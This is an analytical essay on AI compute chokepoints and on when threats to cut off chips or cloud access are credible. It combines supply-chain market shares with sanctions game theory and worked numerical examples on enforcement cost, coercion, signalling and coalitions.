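# When threats to cut off AI computing power are credible, given what enforcement costs the enforcer

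## Compute chokepoints and the cost of using them

Modern AI systems run on specialised chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. In AI policy, the computing power these chips provide is called compute. Developers need it both to train a model and to run it for users. Very few firms make the machines, chips and memory that compute requires, and most of them are in a handful of countries. A compute chokepoint is a point in this supply chain controlled by so few actors that they can cut others off.

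That concentration appeals to people who want enforceable rules for AI. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the usual reasons. Large training runs need facilities that draw a lot of power, so outsiders can detect them. Sellers can refuse to sell a buyer advanced chips, and regulators can count the operations that chips perform. Data and algorithms are much harder to monitor or withhold. Many proposals therefore share a final sanction, the cut-off, in which a rule-breaker loses some or all of its supply of chips, chipmaking tools, cloud services or AI models. The government or company that threatens a cut-off is the enforcer (called the "sender" in the sanctions literature), and the one it hopes to influence is the target.

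A threat to cut off computing power is credible if the enforcer, once defied, would rather carry it out than back down. A cut-off hurts the enforcer too, and the target knows this, so every loss the enforcer would suffer gives the target a reason to doubt that the enforcer would follow through.

### From lithography to the cloud

The chain starts with lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it, according to *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. Japan is strong in other chipmaking equipment.

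ASML's customers include the foundries, factories that make chips to other companies' designs. TSMC of Taiwan took 72.5% of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, against 5.9% for Samsung of South Korea and 5.4% for SMIC of China, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Those shares cover all kinds of chips, including the cheap ones in televisions. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) put TSMC's share of advanced AI chips at 90%. TSMC's lead is less secure in the newest chips. Intel and Samsung both had chips of the new "2-nanometre" generation on the market in early 2026, before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026).

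An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit close beside it and feed it data. Three firms dominate the market. SK hynix of South Korea had about 50% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18%, according to estimates in EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). (The shares add up to 101%, presumably because of rounding.) Samsung may since have overtaken SK hynix. The research firm Bernstein put Samsung's third-quarter sales at $8.7 billion and SK hynix's at $7.6 billion, according to 권 (2026) in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*. Which of the two leads hardly matters for the chokepoint, since both are Korean.

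American companies dominate AI chip design. Nvidia supplies about three-fifths of AI computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026). The data-graphics site Voronoi breaks down shipments in the last quarter of 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 processor. Nvidia had 65.5%, Google about 22%, AMD and Amazon about 5% each, and Huawei of China 3%. If Nvidia alone refused a customer, the customer could try a competitor. The US government is in a much stronger position, because American companies designed about 97% of the computing power shipped that quarter.

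Many developers rent compute instead of buying it. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon held 26% of the world market for cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19%, Google 16%, and Oracle and the Chinese company Alibaba 4% each. Much of that market is ordinary business computing. For AI compute specifically, the research group Epoch AI estimated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Renting matters for enforcement because a provider can close an account immediately, whereas a chip keeps working after delivery. A US rule of November 2026 addresses this kind of remote access.

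No single government controls the whole chain. The United States partly makes up for this with its foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to goods made abroad with American technology. Since December 2024 the rule has covered foreign chipmaking equipment that contains any American-origin chip, and it counts chips made on American machines as American. CSIS concludes that this covers practically every chip on earth. No ally has a comparable power, though the Netherlands and Japan introduced licence requirements for chipmaking tools in 2023. After the first big round of US controls, in October 2022, a US official conceded that they would "lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us".

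The number of governments needed to cut off supply depends on the stage of the supply chain. The Netherlands alone can block sales of new extreme ultraviolet machines. Cutting off memory would require both South Korea and the United States to refuse sales, and the target could keep buying if either decided that refusing would do it too much harm. A joint threat like this is only about as credible as the commitment of its least willing member.

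### Denial and coercion

In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman named this kind of power "weaponized interdependence". They argued that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, and that a state with legal authority over a hub can use it against others, either by watching what passes through (the "panopticon effect") or by shutting others out (the "chokepoint effect"). Earlier liberal theorists had stressed the mutual gains from trade and expected states to behave peacefully because breaking the ties would hurt everyone. Farrell and Newman's main example is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries messages between banks. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury made SWIFT hand over data on suspected terrorist finance, and in 2012 American and European pressure forced it to disconnect sanctioned Iranian banks. The United States has seldom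 shut anyone out of the internet, partly because its institutions are poorly suited to making technology companies drop their users.

Denial means cutting off a target in order to slow it down, and it has been the declared purpose of American chip controls on China. "No way are we going to let them catch up," said Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, in December 2023. There was no condition China could meet to regain access. Denial works to the extent that it keeps chips out of the target's hands, whatever the target believes.

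Coercion aims to change what the target does. It works through the target's expectations, and it needs a promise as well as a threat: supply will continue, or resume, if the target complies. A little algebra shows why. Suppose a company would gain *v* by breaking a rule and lose *c* from a cut-off. It puts the chance of a cut-off at *p* if it breaks the rule and at *q* if it obeys. Breaking the rule is then worth *v* − *pc*, and obeying is worth −*qc*, so the company does better to obey when

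(*p* − *q*) × *c* > *v*.

Suppose *c* is 100 and *v* is 40. If the company thinks *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.1, the left side is 80, which is more than 40, so it obeys. If it suspects that the enforcer will probably cut it off even if it obeys, and puts *q* at 0.6, the left side falls to 30 and it breaks the rule, even though *p* is still 0.9 and it finds the threat as believable as before.

Enforcing a safety rule is coercion in this sense. The enforcer wants the target to accept inspections or stay below some limit on training, and is willing to let it keep buying chips if it does. But a government that has pursued denial for years will find that promise hard to make, because a target that has heard it must never catch up has reason to assign a high *q*.

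American policy has also changed repeatedly, so a target would struggle to estimate either probability. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes how the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule restricted chips to preserve a lead, President Trump scrapped the rule in May 2025 and later relaxed controls on Nvidia's H200 processor while putting a 25% tariff on it, and Congress meanwhile pushed for tighter controls.

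Chatham House also doubts that chips are a lasting chokepoint, because smugglers move them through third countries and developers such as DeepSeek in China have built strong models with less hardware by improving their methods. This is a serious objection to denial, which fails if the target keeps pace anyway, but a weaker one to coercion. A developer that can manage with fewer chips would usually still prefer more, and Chatham House accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' compute. So *c* is smaller but not zero, and it may still be enough where the rule requires little.

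Compute threats also seem better suited to preventing violations than to undoing them. Deterring a developer from starting a forbidden training run is generally easier than compelling it to stop one already under way, which strategists call compellence. By then the developer has spent the money and would have to give in publicly. It may also have stockpiled chips, which would delay the effect of a ban on new ones. CSIS notes that DeepSeek reportedly trained its May 2024 model on Nvidia A100s it had stockpiled before the controls of October 2022. Closing a cloud account works faster if the run is on the enforcer's cloud, but neither step retrieves a model that the developer has finished and copied.

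### Chips for Peace

O'Keefe, who formerly worked at OpenAI, has set out one of the clearer designs for a regime that depends on such threats. The name echoes "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech on nuclear technology, and the United States and its democratic allies would form the core. Member states would make three commitments:

- They would regulate the most capable AI systems at home, to common standards that deal only with catastrophic risks, and would monitor large compute providers to enforce them.
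- They would share the benefits of safe AI, especially with poorer members, through subsidised access to models, dedicated computing capacity or cash.
- They would work together to keep non-members from building or obtaining high-risk systems.

Controls on chips and cloud services belong to the third commitment, but the other two depend on them. O'Keefe compares the power to exclude states from chips and data centres to the control of highly enriched uranium in nuclear agreements. The arrangement could at first resemble COCOM, the Cold War committee through which Western states coordinated their export controls. It could later extend to large amounts of cloud capacity and to the weights of dangerous models (the numbers that make up a trained model). Controls on outsiders would be partly denial, since they would hold back states that never join, and partly coercion, since most states willing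 to accept the whole package could join and get the chips.

Members face a plainer threat of expulsion. They would be subject to a verification regime, a system of inspections and reporting for checking that parties to an agreement comply. A central organisation would set standards and send inspectors, and states would assess one another. A state that failed the checks would risk being expelled and losing its advanced AI hardware and software as a result. Benefit-sharing strengthens the threat by giving members more to lose, but it can also weaken it. O'Keefe warns that a state might leave the agreement and keep the compute and model weights it had received.

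O'Keefe acknowledges that chips have far more harmless uses than enriched uranium does, so withholding them disrupts far more ordinary trade. O'Keefe also notes that nobody yet knows whether states can monitor and enforce such rules at a cost they would accept, and that governments may go easy on their own leading companies. The other members could expel a small importer of chips with little harm to themselves, but expelling the Netherlands or Taiwan would risk their access to ASML's machines or TSMC's factories. The threat of expulsion is therefore weakest against the members whose cooperation the scheme most needs.

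### What the enforcer pays

Enforcement cost is everything the enforcer loses by carrying out a cut-off, including whatever the target does in return. The main kinds are these:

- Lost sales: suppliers forgo the target's orders, a loss that economists have tried to measure.
- Lost research funding: lower revenue leaves suppliers less to spend on the next generation of products.
- Faster substitution: the target invests in its own chips or finds other sellers.
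- Retaliation: the target withholds something the enforcer needs, such as rare earths, of which China processes over 90% of the world's supply.
- Friction with allies: partners whose companies lose business, or who face countermeasures, grow less willing to help.
- Loss of sight: a target that leaves the enforcer's chips and cloud takes its activity out of view.

These costs depend on market conditions. TrendForce reports that in the second quarter of 2026, buyers had booked all of TSMC's capacity at two of its most advanced process generations. During such a shortage, a supplier that refuses one customer can sell much of the same output to another, so lost sales should be smaller than the target's past orders suggest. In a slump, the same refusal would leave factories idle.

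Substitution does a different kind of harm, because it weakens every later threat. Ansari points out that export controls get their leverage from the concentration of manufacturing and would lose it as manufacturing became less concentrated. It is difficult to tell from market shares how far this has gone. SMIC's revenue rose 20% in one quarter of 2026, but that doesn't show that SMIC can replace TSMC's best processors. TrendForce attributes the growth to consumer electronics firms buying ahead, memory shortages and supporting chips for AI servers.

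When one country decides on a cut-off, another may suffer the consequences. When the Netherlands moved closer to American policy, China's ambassador there warned that this would "not be without consequences", and China has passed at least five laws since 2020 that expand its powers to retaliate economically, according to CSIS. Allies also have to adapt when Washington changes its policy. Chatham House advises them to spread their digital infrastructure across like-minded states, which would in time leave the United States with less to withhold.

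Losing the ability to observe a customer is a particular problem for a verification regime. Farrell and Newman's two effects conflict here because a cloud provider can observe a customer only while serving it. An enforcer that expels a violator loses part of its ability to see whether the violation continues, just when it has most reason to check.

Whether a government would accept these costs depends on the violation. It might accept all of them to stop a training run that it believed could cause mass deaths, but none of them over a late inspection report. The target can make the same calculation. Anyone assessing a regime that relies on cutting off compute therefore has to ask which enforcers would accept the costs, for which violations, and whether the target would believe they would.

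## Bargaining models of costly threats

In the simplest model of a cut-off, the enforcer announces a rule and threatens to cut off a target that breaks it. The target then complies or defies. If it defies, the enforcer carries out the threat or backs down. Game theorists solve games like this backwards, from the last move to the first, because a sensible target bases its choice on what the enforcer would do next.

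So suppose the target has already broken the rule. The enforcer would gain *B* from a return to compliance, and a cut-off would secure one with probability *q* (a new use of the letter, which now stands for the cut-off's chance of working). Following through also earns the enforcer a reputation for resolve, worth *R* to it in later disputes, and costs it *C*, the enforcement cost. Altogether, carrying out the threat is worth *qB* + *R* − *C*. Backing down is worth −*A*, where *A* is the back-down cost, meaning whatever the enforcer loses at home or in reputation by failing to act. The threat is therefore credible when

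*qB* + *R* + *A* > *C*.

This condition excludes damage the violation has already done, because a cut-off can't undo it. *B* covers only what compliance can still save, which may be little once a developer has finished a forbidden model. The threat's credibility then depends mostly on the enforcer's reputation and what it would lose by backing down.

### A worked example

Suppose *B* is 100, *q* is 0.2, *R* is 10 and *A* is 5. The left side is then 20 + 10 + 5 = 35, so the threat is not credible if the cut-off would cost the enforcer 50. A target that knows these numbers will ignore the threat, however much the cut-off would hurt it.

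Usually the target has to guess at *C*. Suppose it knows only that *C* lies somewhere between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. The enforcer acts if *C* is below 35, so the target expects enforcement with probability 0.35. If breaking the rule is worth 30 to the target, a cut-off that would do it 100 of harm is enough to deter it, since the expected harm is 35. A cut-off that would do 80 of harm is too weak, because the expected harm is only 28. The dividing line is 30 ÷ 0.35, or about 86. (For simplicity, the target here keeps its 30 even if it later gives in.)

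The enforcer could also threaten something narrower, such as stopping sales of the newest processors but not older chips or cloud accounts. Suppose this lowers *q* to 0.15, the enforcement cost to 20 and the harm to 40. The left side is then 15 + 10 + 5 = 30, which exceeds 20, so the threat is credible. A target that knows this complies, because it would otherwise gain 30 but certainly suffer 40 in harm. The narrow cut-off does less than half the harm of the harshest one above but deters better, because the target is certain it will happen.

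That advantage depends on the target knowing how little the measure would cost the enforcer. If the target knew only that *C* was uniformly distributed between 0 and 40, it would put the chance of enforcement at 0.75 and the expected harm at exactly 30, and have no reason to prefer compliance. The example also holds *A* and *R* fixed, but voters who wanted the full cut-off might see the narrow one as backing down, which would lower *R*.

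### Three ways for a threat to fail

Hovi, Huseby and Sprinz (2005), in *When Do (Imposed) Economic Sanctions Work?*, solve a similar game. Once the target has violated a norm, the enforcer chooses between "potent" sanctions, which would make the target yield, "lenient" sanctions, which wouldn't, and no sanctions. Domestic groups that want action punish a government that does nothing, and punish it less if it imposes lenient sanctions. The enforcer prefers potent sanctions to inaction when the continuing damage from the violation, plus the domestic punishment for doing nothing, exceeds what the sanctions would cost until the target yields. This is the credibility condition with *q* equal to 1 and *R* equal to 0. It also shows that the enforcer benefits when a target would yield quickly, because sanctions that last weeks cost less than sanctions that last years.

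Lenient sanctions can be a government's best choice even when everyone knows they will fail, if they cost little and avert a good deal of criticism. Setting *q* to 0 in the credibility condition gives the same result. With *R* at 10 and *A* at 5, the enforcer would carry out any futile measure that cost it less than 15. A threat can therefore be credible but useless, and we can't infer from a government's willingness to act whether the target would yield.

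Hovi and colleagues give three reasons why a rational target might defy a threat. It may doubt that the enforcer will impose sanctions, consider the sanctions a lesser evil than giving in, or expect to suffer them whatever it does. If the target has judged correctly, imposing the sanctions won't change its decision. They conclude that imposed sanctions work only when the target has misjudged one of these points and then corrects its mistake.

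They offer some illustrations but do not claim that these prove the theory. In 1933 Britain threatened trade measures unless Moscow called off the trial of six British citizens. Moscow apparently took the threat for a bluff, and a Soviet court convicted five of them and imprisoned two. Britain imposed a far-reaching embargo within about a week, and the prisoners were free soon after talks began in June. Libya, by contrast, refused for years to hand over two suspects in the Lockerbie airliner bombing, partly because it mistakenly believed that the United States would keep United Nations sanctions in place even if it complied. It handed them over after the Security Council promised in a resolution to suspend the sanctions in return.

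The Libyan problem is acute for an enforcer that also pursues denial. Suppose a cut-off brings the enforcer a further benefit *D* from slowing the target's progress, whether or not the target complies. Adding *D* to the left side of the condition makes the threat more credible. In the worked example, a *D* of 40 raises the left side from 35 to 75, which exceeds the cut-off's cost *C* of 50, so the threat becomes credible. But *D* also gives the enforcer a reason to cut off a target that has complied. When *D* is 40 and *C* is 50, the enforcer would still rather go on selling. When *D* is 60, only its reputation for keeping promises holds it back. The enforcement cost therefore helps reassure a compliant target, which can expect supplies to continue partly because stopping them would hurt the enforcer.

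### Threats in a continuing relationship

A reputation is valuable only if there will be further disputes, so it has no value in a single-round game. *Sanctions* (Eaton and Engers 1990, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 1992) models a relationship that continues indefinitely. In each period, the target chooses a level of compliance between 0 and 1, and the enforcer decides whether to impose sanctions that hurt both of them.

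If both sides choose at the same moment and care enough about the future, almost any outcome can last, from no compliance to as much as the target would accept to avoid permanent sanctions. Game theorists call this the folk theorem. As both sides become very patient, the enforcement cost stops affecting the result, because an enforcer would accept any finite cost for permanent compliance. Because the folk theorem rules out so little, Eaton and Engers apply two stricter tests. One requires each side to respond only to things that still affect its present and future payoffs. The other admits only outcomes that also arise in long games with a fixed end. Under either test, the enforcer gets no compliance when both sides choose at the same moment.

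The enforcer does much better if the two sides take turns and its sanctions are contingent, meaning that it sets a threshold and sanctions apply only while the target's compliance is below it. The target can end the sanctions by meeting the threshold, without waiting for the enforcer to reconsider. Eaton and Engers compare this to the Jackson Amendment, an American law that made normal trade terms conditional on free emigration. With contingent sanctions, the threat alone can be enough, even though carrying it out would hurt the enforcer.

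How much compliance the threat secures depends on what sanctions would cost each side. In their linear example, sanctions at compliance level *a* would cost the enforcer *f* + *ga* and the target *h* − *ka*. The enforcer's cost rises with *a* because a more compliant target brings it more benefits for sanctions to spoil. When both sides are equally patient and can respond quickly, compliance settles near the level at which sanctions would hurt them equally:

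*a* = (*h* − *f*) ÷ (*g* + *k*).

If *h* = 0.8, *f* = 0.3 and *g* = *k* = 0.5, compliance is 0.5. Raising *f*, the fixed part of the enforcer's cost, to 0.5 lowers compliance to 0.3, although nobody imposes sanctions in either case. If *f* is as large as *h*, compliance can fall to zero. A more patient side also gets more of what it wants. With the original costs and a target twice as patient as the enforcer, compliance drops from 0.5 to about 0.13. A government that needs results before the next election would bargain from a weak position against a company or state that can wait.

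Counterintuitively, harsher sanctions can achieve less. In one numerical case, making sanctions slightly worse for the target lowers the highest sustainable compliance from full to about half. This happens because a target under an overwhelming threat would reliably deliver slightly less than full compliance if the enforcer let it. The enforcer therefore sees no point in bearing a round of sanctions over a small shortfall, and the target exploits this. The finding may be fragile because full compliance cannot be sustained in games with a fixed end.

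Eaton and Engers also analyse one-off concessions, such as releasing a hostage or ceding territory. The target may hold out until sanctions begin and then give in almost at once, even though both sides knew everything from the start. This contradicts Hovi and colleagues, who find that imposed sanctions cannot work under complete information. In their model, a target that yields keeps nothing from its violation, whereas in Eaton and Engers's model it benefits from the time before it yields. Hovi and colleagues concede in a footnote that some governments break rules until serious sanctions loom, citing President George W. Bush's steel tariffs, which the United States dropped after the European Union had won the right to retaliate. A limit on AI training would invite the same behaviour if a developer could finish a run before the cut-off took effect and then announce that it would comply.

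Enforcers can delay as well. If the prospect of sanctions is enough to make the target give in, the enforcer would rather wait than hurt itself by imposing sanctions now. But a target that expects the enforcer to wait has less reason to give in quickly. In equilibrium, the enforcer imposes sanctions at random, the target sometimes gives in before they start and sometimes only after, and compliance tends to come late.

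Jeremy Bulow and Kenneth Rogoff argued in 1989 that if punishing a defaulting government is costly to its creditors, they "will not be paid a peso". Eaton and Engers reach a different conclusion by assuming that the enforcer can commit itself, if only for an instant, to sanctions that respond to the target's next move. A supply contract would come fairly close to this if it automatically halted deliveries after a failed inspection and resumed them after a successful one, but an agency that decided each case afresh would not.

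The model also assumes a single enforcer with no internal divisions, a single target that cannot retaliate, and no private information. Each assumption is doubtful for chips. Eaton and Engers expect private information to make delay and actual sanctions more likely.

### Uncertainty on both sides

In *A Theory of Economic Sanctions and Issue Linkage* (2004), the political scientists Dean Lacy and Emerson Niou model a dispute in which the enforcer is unsure how badly the target wants to break the rule, and the target is unsure how much loss the enforcer will accept. They argue that sanctions have most of their effect as threats, before they are imposed. Hovi and colleagues single this model out because it allows imposed sanctions to succeed, unlike most earlier models, though only if the players randomise between yielding and resisting.

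Uncertainty on both sides also explains why the visible record of sanctions looks so poor. The worked example can be extended to 100 disputes in which the target's gain from breaking the rule is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100, and only the target knows it. A cut-off would do the target 100 units of harm, and the target still puts the chance of enforcement at 0.35. The 35 targets that would gain less than 35 therefore obey, and the other 65 break the rule. The enforcer backs down against about 42 of them and cuts off about 23. With *q* at 0.2, about 5 of those cut-offs work.

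Counting only the cut-offs that happened would give a success rate of 20%. Counting the threats as well gives about 40%, and in most of those successes the only thing to observe is that the target kept to the rule. This difference is due to the selection effect. Drezner (2003) argues more generally, in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, that a target that would rather concede than suffer sanctions has every reason to concede before they start, so most successful coercion should end at the threat stage.

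A second selection effect, which Hovi and colleagues mention but largely set aside, works in the other direction. An enforcer whose threat has failed can reconsider, and it will tend to go ahead only where it still expects results. Suppose that half of the 65 violators would never give way, that the other half would do so 40% of the time, and that the enforcer can tell them apart. The left side of the credibility condition is then only 15 for the stubborn half and 55 for the rest. The enforcer still cuts off about 23 targets, but now about 7 of them yield, a success rate of 31%. Targets that are actually sanctioned are therefore less likely to yield than threatened targets in general, but they may be more likely to yield than other targets that have defied a threat. Estimating how far these biases distort the published success rates requires statistical analysis.

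In the example, all 100 targets wanted to break the rule. Some real targets would comply even without a threat, and an outside observer can't tell them from the ones the threat deterred. A year without violations therefore doesn't necessarily mean the threat worked.

### Friends and adversaries

In the models so far, the target weighs only the gain from a violation against the harm from a cut-off. *The Sanctions Paradox* (Drezner 1999) adds the expectation of future conflict. A state that gives in to an adversary loses the point at issue, but it also looks weak and may hand over something the adversary can use against it in the next dispute. Allies expect few such disputes, so a state that gives in to an ally loses little beyond the point at issue.

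Expected conflict makes the enforcer keener to act and the target more reluctant to yield. Drezner's (1998) formal model, in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion*, also predicts that an enforcer will threaten a friend with sanctions only when the enforcer would lose little and the target would lose a great deal. The table below shows the resulting pattern, with rows for how much more the target would lose than the enforcer.

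| Gap in costs | Little future conflict expected | Much future conflict expected |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Significant concessions | Moderate concessions |
| Small | No attempt at coercion | Minor concessions |

The earlier numbers can reproduce the bottom right-hand cell. The full cut-off costs the enforcer 50 and was not credible. Against an adversary, a show of resolve might be worth 40 instead of 10, while the chance of success might fall from 0.2 to 0.1. The left side becomes 10 + 40 + 5 = 55, so the threat is now credible. But if giving in would also lose the target 80 in future disputes, the target has 110 at stake against 100 of harm. It refuses, and the enforcer carries out a costly cut-off for little or no gain.

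Drezner opens by comparing two cases from the early 1990s. Sanctions cost Iraq roughly half its pre-war national product, and it still would not leave Kuwait. The United States withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel over new settlements in the occupied territories, and in 1992 a new Israeli government agreed to freeze them. The comparison is suggestive, but the demands differed in many other ways, and Israeli voters had replaced the government that refused. A later comparison in the book is closer to the problem of enforcing a safety rule. In the 1970s, American economic pressure was enough to make South Korea give up its nuclear weapons programme. North Korea faced similar pressure in the 1990s but would not accept the American terms without substantial inducements.

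If Drezner is right, American threats to withhold compute should be most believable against China but win the fewest concessions from it. They should work best on friendly countries that need American chips more than America needs those countries. His model predicts that the United States won't attempt such threats against friendly countries with chokepoints of their own, such as the Netherlands.

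Drezner's model takes the expected level of conflict as given, but a cut-off may itself lead the target to expect more conflict, which would make the next demand harder to win. Eaton and Engers would probably attribute the target's resistance to the two sides' costs and patience, since in their model a concession today gives the enforcer no extra leverage tomorrow. On their account, an enforcer could win more from an adversary with a cut-off that hurt the adversary more and the enforcer less, whereas Drezner expects this to help only marginally.

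### When high costs accompany concessions

In every model so far, a higher enforcement cost weakens the enforcer's bargaining position, other things being equal. But Langlois and Langlois (2010), in *Costly Interference*, find that among sanctions already under way, the target should be more likely to give in when the enforcer's costs are higher. They treat sanctions as a mix of bargaining and a war of attrition, a contest in which both sides bear costs until one quits and loses. In equilibrium, each side acts so that the other is indifferent between accepting a poor offer and fighting on, which they call "countervailing".

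In a simple war of attrition, suppose the cut-off costs the enforcer *k* for every month it lasts, and the target's surrender would be worth 100 to it. If the monthly chance of surrender were above *k* ÷ 100, the enforcer would certainly hold on, and the target, unable to outlast it, would do better to surrender at once. If the chance were lower, the enforcer would give up, so the target would only have to wait. The struggle can therefore continue only if the chance is exactly *k* ÷ 100, which is 5% a month when the cut-off costs the enforcer 5 and 20% when it costs 20. By the same reasoning, the more the target is suffering, the more likely the enforcer is to quit.

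The calculation is the same as in the credibility condition, but without *R* and *A*. In that condition, *q* was fixed, so a high *C* could make the enforcer back down. In a war of attrition, *q* adjusts until *qB* equals *C*, so *q* must rise when *C* does.

Langlois and Langlois present this as a challenge to the conventional view of costs, but it doesn't follow that an enforcer could win concessions by making a cut-off more expensive for itself. The target in such an equilibrium isn't responding to the enforcer's pain as such. The two sides' odds of quitting have to balance for the contest to continue at all, and real governments may be nowhere near that balance. Raising *C* could simply make the enforcer give up, or deter it from starting. (Paying a visible cost may impress the target for a separate reason, as a signal of resolve.)

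The selection effect can produce the same correlation without any war of attrition. Of the 65 violators in the earlier example, half would never yield and the other half would yield 40% of the time. The enforcer carries out a cut-off that costs it less than 15 against either kind, and those cut-offs work 20% of the time. It carries out one that costs between 15 and 55 only against the targets that might yield, so those work 40% of the time. The higher-cost cut-offs succeed twice as often because enforcers accept a high cost only when the target is likely enough to yield, and the cost itself contributes nothing to their success.

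If the data showed that costly sanctions succeeded more often, the finding would fit Langlois and Langlois, but it would also fit an ordinary model in which costs only discourage enforcement. To distinguish the two explanations, a researcher would need to know about the threats that enforcers abandoned because of the cost. Eaton and Engers predict that high enforcement costs lead to low compliance across a whole relationship, including the years in which nothing happens. That prediction and Langlois and Langlois's prediction about sanctions under way could both be true.

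### The enforcer's own companies

The models above treat the enforcer as a single actor with a given cost, but in practice a government decides on a cut-off and companies lose the sales. In *When Are Sanctions Effective?*, Bapat and Kwon (2015) model this division. A government that bars its firms from a market may cause them to lose it to foreign competitors, so it often has reason to enforce its own sanctions half-heartedly. Bapat and Kwon find that sanctions are most likely to succeed when the enforcer's firms hold a moderate share of the target's market, and that governments tend to impose sanctions only where conditions are bad for success.

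The worked example can yield both results if harm and cost depend on market share. Suppose each percentage point of the target's market held by the enforcer's companies adds 1 to the harm a cut-off would do and 0.7 to its cost to the enforcer, while the left side of the credibility condition stays at 35 and the target's gain from violation stays at 30. At a 20% share, the cut-off costs the enforcer 14, so the threat is credible, but the harm of 20 is less than the target's gain. The target breaks the rule, and the enforcer imposes sanctions that fail. At 60%, the harm exceeds the gain, but the cost is 42, so the enforcer backs down. The threat is both credible and strong enough only between 30% and 50%, where the target complies and the enforcer never has to impose sanctions. Sanctions are therefore observed only at low shares, where they fail.

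The boundaries come from invented numbers, and different numbers would shift or remove them. If the enforcer's cost rose by only 0.3 per point of market share, it would reach just 30 at a complete monopoly, and the threat would stay credible up to a 100% share. Credibility turns on how fast the enforcer's losses grow compared with the target's, and that depends heavily on competitors. A supplier with weak foreign rivals may lose a year's sales and then win its customers back, whereas one with strong rivals may lose them permanently.

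Assessing a threat to cut off chips therefore requires looking beyond American designers' worldwide dominance to their share of the target's market and the competitors that would fill the gap there. A government may also announce a cut-off but enforce it loosely, by tolerating resellers or granting generous licences. A target that expected loose enforcement would discount the threat even if it was certain that the government would announce the cut-off.

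Eaton and Engers leave aside the case of several enforcers acting together, but in a model with competing firms, a coalition can change both the harm to the target and the cost to the enforcer. Suppose the enforcer's companies hold 50% of the target's market and an ally's companies hold another 30%. If the enforcer acts alone, the harm is 50 and the cost is 35, which puts the threat at the limit of credibility. If the ally joins in, the harm rises to 80. The enforcer's cost probably falls too, because the ally's companies are no longer there to take over its customers. At 0.5 per point of market share instead of 0.7, the cost would be 25, well below that limit. However, once the enforcer's companies have left, the ally can earn more by staying in the market than it could before.

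## Costly signals and commitment: theory, experiments and surveys

Enforcement costs make a threat less credible beforehand, but an enforcer that accepts them gives the target evidence that it cares about the violation. A government that stops profitable chip exports over a safety violation gives up money that an indifferent government would have kept. Economists call such an act a costly signal.

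The enforcer can also signal before anyone breaks a rule. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways for leaders to do this. One is sinking costs, which means spending money now that can't be recovered, such as on mobilising troops. The other is tying hands, which means arranging a penalty that the leader will suffer only if they fail to follow through. The standard example is a public threat that voters would punish the leader for abandoning.

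Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, classifies costly signals by when the signaller bears the cost and whether the cost depends on what it does later, which gives four mechanisms. Installment costs are future costs that the signaller bears whatever happens. Reducible costs come up front, but the signaller can offset them by carrying out the threat. Bomb shelters are an example, because they cost money now and reduce the losses in a war.

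| Mechanism | When the enforcer pays | Effect of following through | Chip or cloud example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Now | None | A government suspends chip exports for a month as a demonstration, and the suppliers never recover the sales |
| Tied hands | Later | Avoids the cost | A cloud company agrees to pay a penalty if it keeps serving a customer that has failed an inspection |
| Installment costs | Later | None | A government commits itself to ten years of funding for inspectors who trace exported chips |
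| Reducible costs | Now | Offsets the cost | A government stockpiles rare earths, which would soften the target's retaliation |

Most real actions combine these mechanisms. Mobilising troops incurs sunk costs, improves the odds of winning and puts the leader's reputation at risk. One weakness of installment costs is that a later government may stop paying them.

### Telling a resolved enforcer from a bluffer

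Suppose a cut-off would cost any enforcer 50 and would always bring the target back into compliance. A resolved enforcer values compliance at 100, so if the target defied it, it would carry out the cut-off and come out 50 ahead. An indifferent enforcer values compliance at only 20, so it would back down. The target can't tell which kind it faces, and it will obey only an enforcer it believes to be resolved.

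A resolved enforcer gets 100 instead of 50 if the target believes it from the start, so it would accept a sunk cost of up to 50 to be believed. An indifferent enforcer would accept no more than 20. A sunk cost of 30 therefore lets the target tell them apart, because the resolved enforcer would accept it and end up with 70, while the indifferent one would lose 10 by doing the same. Both would accept a cost of 10 and neither would accept 60, so the target couldn't tell them apart at either level.

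The upper limit of 50 equals the enforcement cost, because a resolved enforcer that is believed doesn't have to carry out the cut-off. If a cut-off cost 90, any signal costing between 20 and 90 would separate resolved from unresolved enforcers. If it cost 110, even the enforcer that values compliance at 100 would back down, leaving no resolved enforcers. A higher enforcement cost therefore makes it easier for a resolved enforcer to stand out, as long as the cost stays below the value it places on compliance.

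Tying hands instead changes what the enforcer will later want to do. Suppose the enforcer arranges a penalty of 40 for backing down. The indifferent enforcer would now lose 30 by carrying out a cut-off and 40 by backing down, so it would carry out the cut-off. In the credibility condition, the penalty raises the enforcer's back-down cost. The target no longer needs to know which kind of enforcer it faces, because both would act.

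Some targets will break the rule anyway. If one in ten does, an indifferent enforcer with tied hands expects a payoff of 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 30 = 15, so tying its hands is still worthwhile. A resolved enforcer expects 95 with tied hands and 65 with a sunk cost of 30. But tied hands also produce more cut-offs. If half of all enforcers are indifferent, a cut-off happens in 10% of disputes when all enforcers tie their hands, and in 5% when only resolved enforcers send a signal, by sinking costs.

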